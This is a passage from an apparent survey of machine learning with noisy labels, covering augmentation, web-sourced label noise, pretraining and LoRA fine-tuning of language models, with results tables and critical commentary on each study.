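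Pereira and colleagues found an even smaller benefit from augmentation on Clothing1M, where the label noise is real. With a 50-layer network, combining random crops, CutMix and AutoAugment raised accuracy from 70.3% without augmentation to 71.9%, a gain of 1.6 points. On CIFAR-10 with 40% synthetic asymmetric noise, where the baseline was also 70.3%, the same combination raised best accuracy to 83.2%, a gain of 12.9 points.

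The ranking of augmentations also changed. Within DivideMix, replacing mixup with CutMix and adding AutoAugment gave the highest peak accuracy in every CIFAR setting with synthetic noise. On Clothing1M, that version scored 69.95%, below the plain network, while DivideMix with mixup and AutoAugment reached 75.1%.

Something other than real noise may explain these small gains. Both Clothing1M experiments started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which already have useful features, and a million training images leave less need for augmentation. Kang and colleagues also cut their starting learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 on this dataset, which weakens one of the main parts of their recipe.

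These datasets also cannot show how protection changes as noise rises. Each has a single, estimated noise rate, and no correctly labelled version of its full training set exists for measuring the gap to clean training. Animal-10N and Clothing1M differ in much more than their noise rates, so the drop in gain from 5.1 to 2.9 points is not evidence of a trend. CIFAR-10N has three noise rates for the same images, but the highest comes from deliberately selecting wrong labels.

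### Web mistakes at chosen rates

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) varied the rate of real labelling mistakes. They collected pictures from image searches and had three to five people check each label. They then replaced between 0% and 80% of the correctly labelled training pictures in two datasets with wrongly labelled ones from the web. The datasets were Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 models of car and only about 8,000 training pictures. For comparison, they also made versions with symmetric noise at the same rates.

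They trained a large convolutional network, either from scratch or starting from ImageNet weights, and tuned each method at every noise rate. Standard training already included weight decay, dropout and augmentation, so the next two columns show the effect of tuning weight decay and dropout. The noise layer is a learned transition matrix at the end of the network. The figures are peak accuracies averaged over ten noise rates.

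| Dataset and start | Noise | Standard | Tuned weight decay | Tuned dropout | Mixup | Noise layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | Symmetric | 58.3 | failed to train | 59.3 | 60.7 | 58.7 |
| | Web | 64.9 | failed to train | 65.7 | 66.0 | 64.6 |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | Symmetric | 82.3 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 81.7 | 82.3 |
| | Web | 81.6 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | Symmetric | 53.8 | failed to train | 62.8 | 64.2 | 53.9 |
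| | Web | 77.7 | failed to train | 84.1 | 82.5 | 77.6 |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained | Symmetric | 70.0 | 72.2 | 71.7 | 73.1 | 69.7 |
| | Web | 82.4 | 84.3 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 82.4 |

Web noise did much less damage than symmetric noise in three of the four pairs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that web mistakes resemble correct pictures more closely. Many of the wrong pictures also belong to none of the dataset's classes. A picture of something else labelled as a car model wastes a training example, but it doesn't teach the network to mistake one model for another. The mistakes in CIFAR-10N do teach the network to confuse classes, which may be why its human labels were harder than synthetic ones.

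Under web noise, accuracy also fell less after its peak, and hardly at all on Stanford Cars, so techniques that delay memorisation have less of a drop to prevent. On Mini-ImageNet at a 50% noise rate, Jiang and colleagues' method, which combines mixup with a preference for low-loss examples, raised peak accuracy by 16.3 points under symmetric noise but by only 2.4 under web noise.

The noise layer scored within 0.4 points of standard training in all eight rows. A transition matrix has no row for a picture whose true class is missing from the dataset, so it can do little about web noise. Dropout and mixup helped most on Stanford Cars, the smaller dataset.

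Averaging over ten noise rates hides any trend across them, and the rates include 0%, so part of each gain may not come from protection against noise. Jiang and colleagues also reported the trial with the highest accuracy on clean validation pictures, so the gains are upper limits.

### Starting from a pretrained network

In the same table, regularisers still helped pretrained networks, but by much less than they helped networks trained from scratch. On Stanford Cars with web noise, tuned dropout added 6.4 points from scratch and 1.4 after pretraining, while mixup added 4.8 and 2.6. With symmetric noise, dropout's gain fell from 9.0 to 1.7 points and mixup's from 10.4 to 3.1. The results on Mini-ImageNet are weaker evidence, because its pictures come from ImageNet and the pretrained network had already learned those classes from correct labels.

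Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, measured how the benefit of pretraining changes with label noise. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs, with image crops and flips, and averaged five runs. Every label flip changed the class. One version started from random weights, another from ImageNet weights, and a third from weights learned on the CIFAR-10 images without labels, by matching altered versions of the same image.

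| Noise rate | From scratch | ImageNet weights | Pretrained on the same pictures | Gain from ImageNet weights | Gain from the same pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 87.3 | 86.5 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 73.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| 60% | 59.5 | 74.0 | 77.5 | 14.5 | 18.0 |
| 80% | 27.3 | 33.7 | 57.2 | 6.4 | 29.9 |

The gain from ImageNet weights more than doubles from clean labels to 60% noise, then drops at 80%, where the spread between runs is 7.2 points. Szczecina and colleagues write that ImageNet weights give little or no advantage at high noise, but their figure at 60% contradicts this. Pretraining on the same pictures still gives a gain at 80%.

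Its benefit was smaller on human labels. It added 6.0 points on the worst CIFAR-10N set, compared with 9.8 with 40% synthetic noise, and 3.7 points on CIFAR-100N, compared with 9.0. The pretraining ran for half as many epochs in the tests on human labels, but most of the benefit had already appeared by that point.

Training all these networks for only ten epochs was a form of early stopping. When Szczecina and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, the pretrained network overfitted too, but more slowly. They didn't vary weight decay, dropout or augmentation, so their results can't show how much a pretrained network still gains from them.

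Freezing the pretrained weights is a much stronger restriction. Szczecina and colleagues compared two ways of using DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, on the EuroSAT satellite images. Training the whole network gave 96.8% on clean labels and 92.9% at 40% noise, while training only a linear classifier on frozen features gave 94.4% and 92.6%. The advantage of full training shrank to less than half a point at 40% noise, which agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that frozen features did better at high noise rates.

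### Fine-tuning language models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) studies three language models fine-tuned to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, with a share of the training labels flipped. Training updated all 124 million weights in GPT-2. Qwen2 (0.5 billion weights) and Llama-2 (7 billion) were trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them.

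| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

All three models lost less than four points at 20% noise and between 9 and 37 points at 40%. A steep fall is to be expected, because flipping 40% of the labels with two classes leaves the correct label only 0.2 ahead of the wrong one, the same margin as 72% symmetric noise over ten classes. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of labels flipped than with none, which suggests that single results can be off by several points.

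The damage varied on other tasks. Llama-2's score on a question-answering dataset fell from 85.7 to 52.2 when random answers replaced 30% of the correct ones, but only to 73.9 when they replaced 40%. Replacing 40% of the reference sentences in a translation dataset with unrelated ones lowered the model's translation score only from 52.0 to 50.4.

LoRA is a kind of regulariser. To each chosen weight matrix it adds a product BA of two thin matrices, whose width r is the rank. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, about 2%. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) gives a theory in which a lower rank limits how many wrong labels the additions can memorise but fits the true pattern less well, so the best rank balances the two effects. But two such additions in each of 12 layers still hold about 295,000 numbers, which is more than the number of examples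 in many text datasets, so the limit may slow memorisation more than prevent it.

Kim and colleagues (2024), cited in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA and similar methods were generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates from 20% to 60%. The Qwen2 figures show that this robustness doesn't guarantee good accuracy. There is less evidence for vision-language models. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) describes research on noisy labels as still limited for prompt learning, which trains a few input vectors and typically leaves the model frozen.

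Pretrained language models can still benefit from ordinary regularisers too. As described earlier, weight decay helped BERT a great deal when many labels were random. That noise was synthetic, though, and *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* also cites a 2022 finding by Zhu and others that BERT handles synthetic noise well but degrades substantially when mistakes depend on the text, as real ones do.
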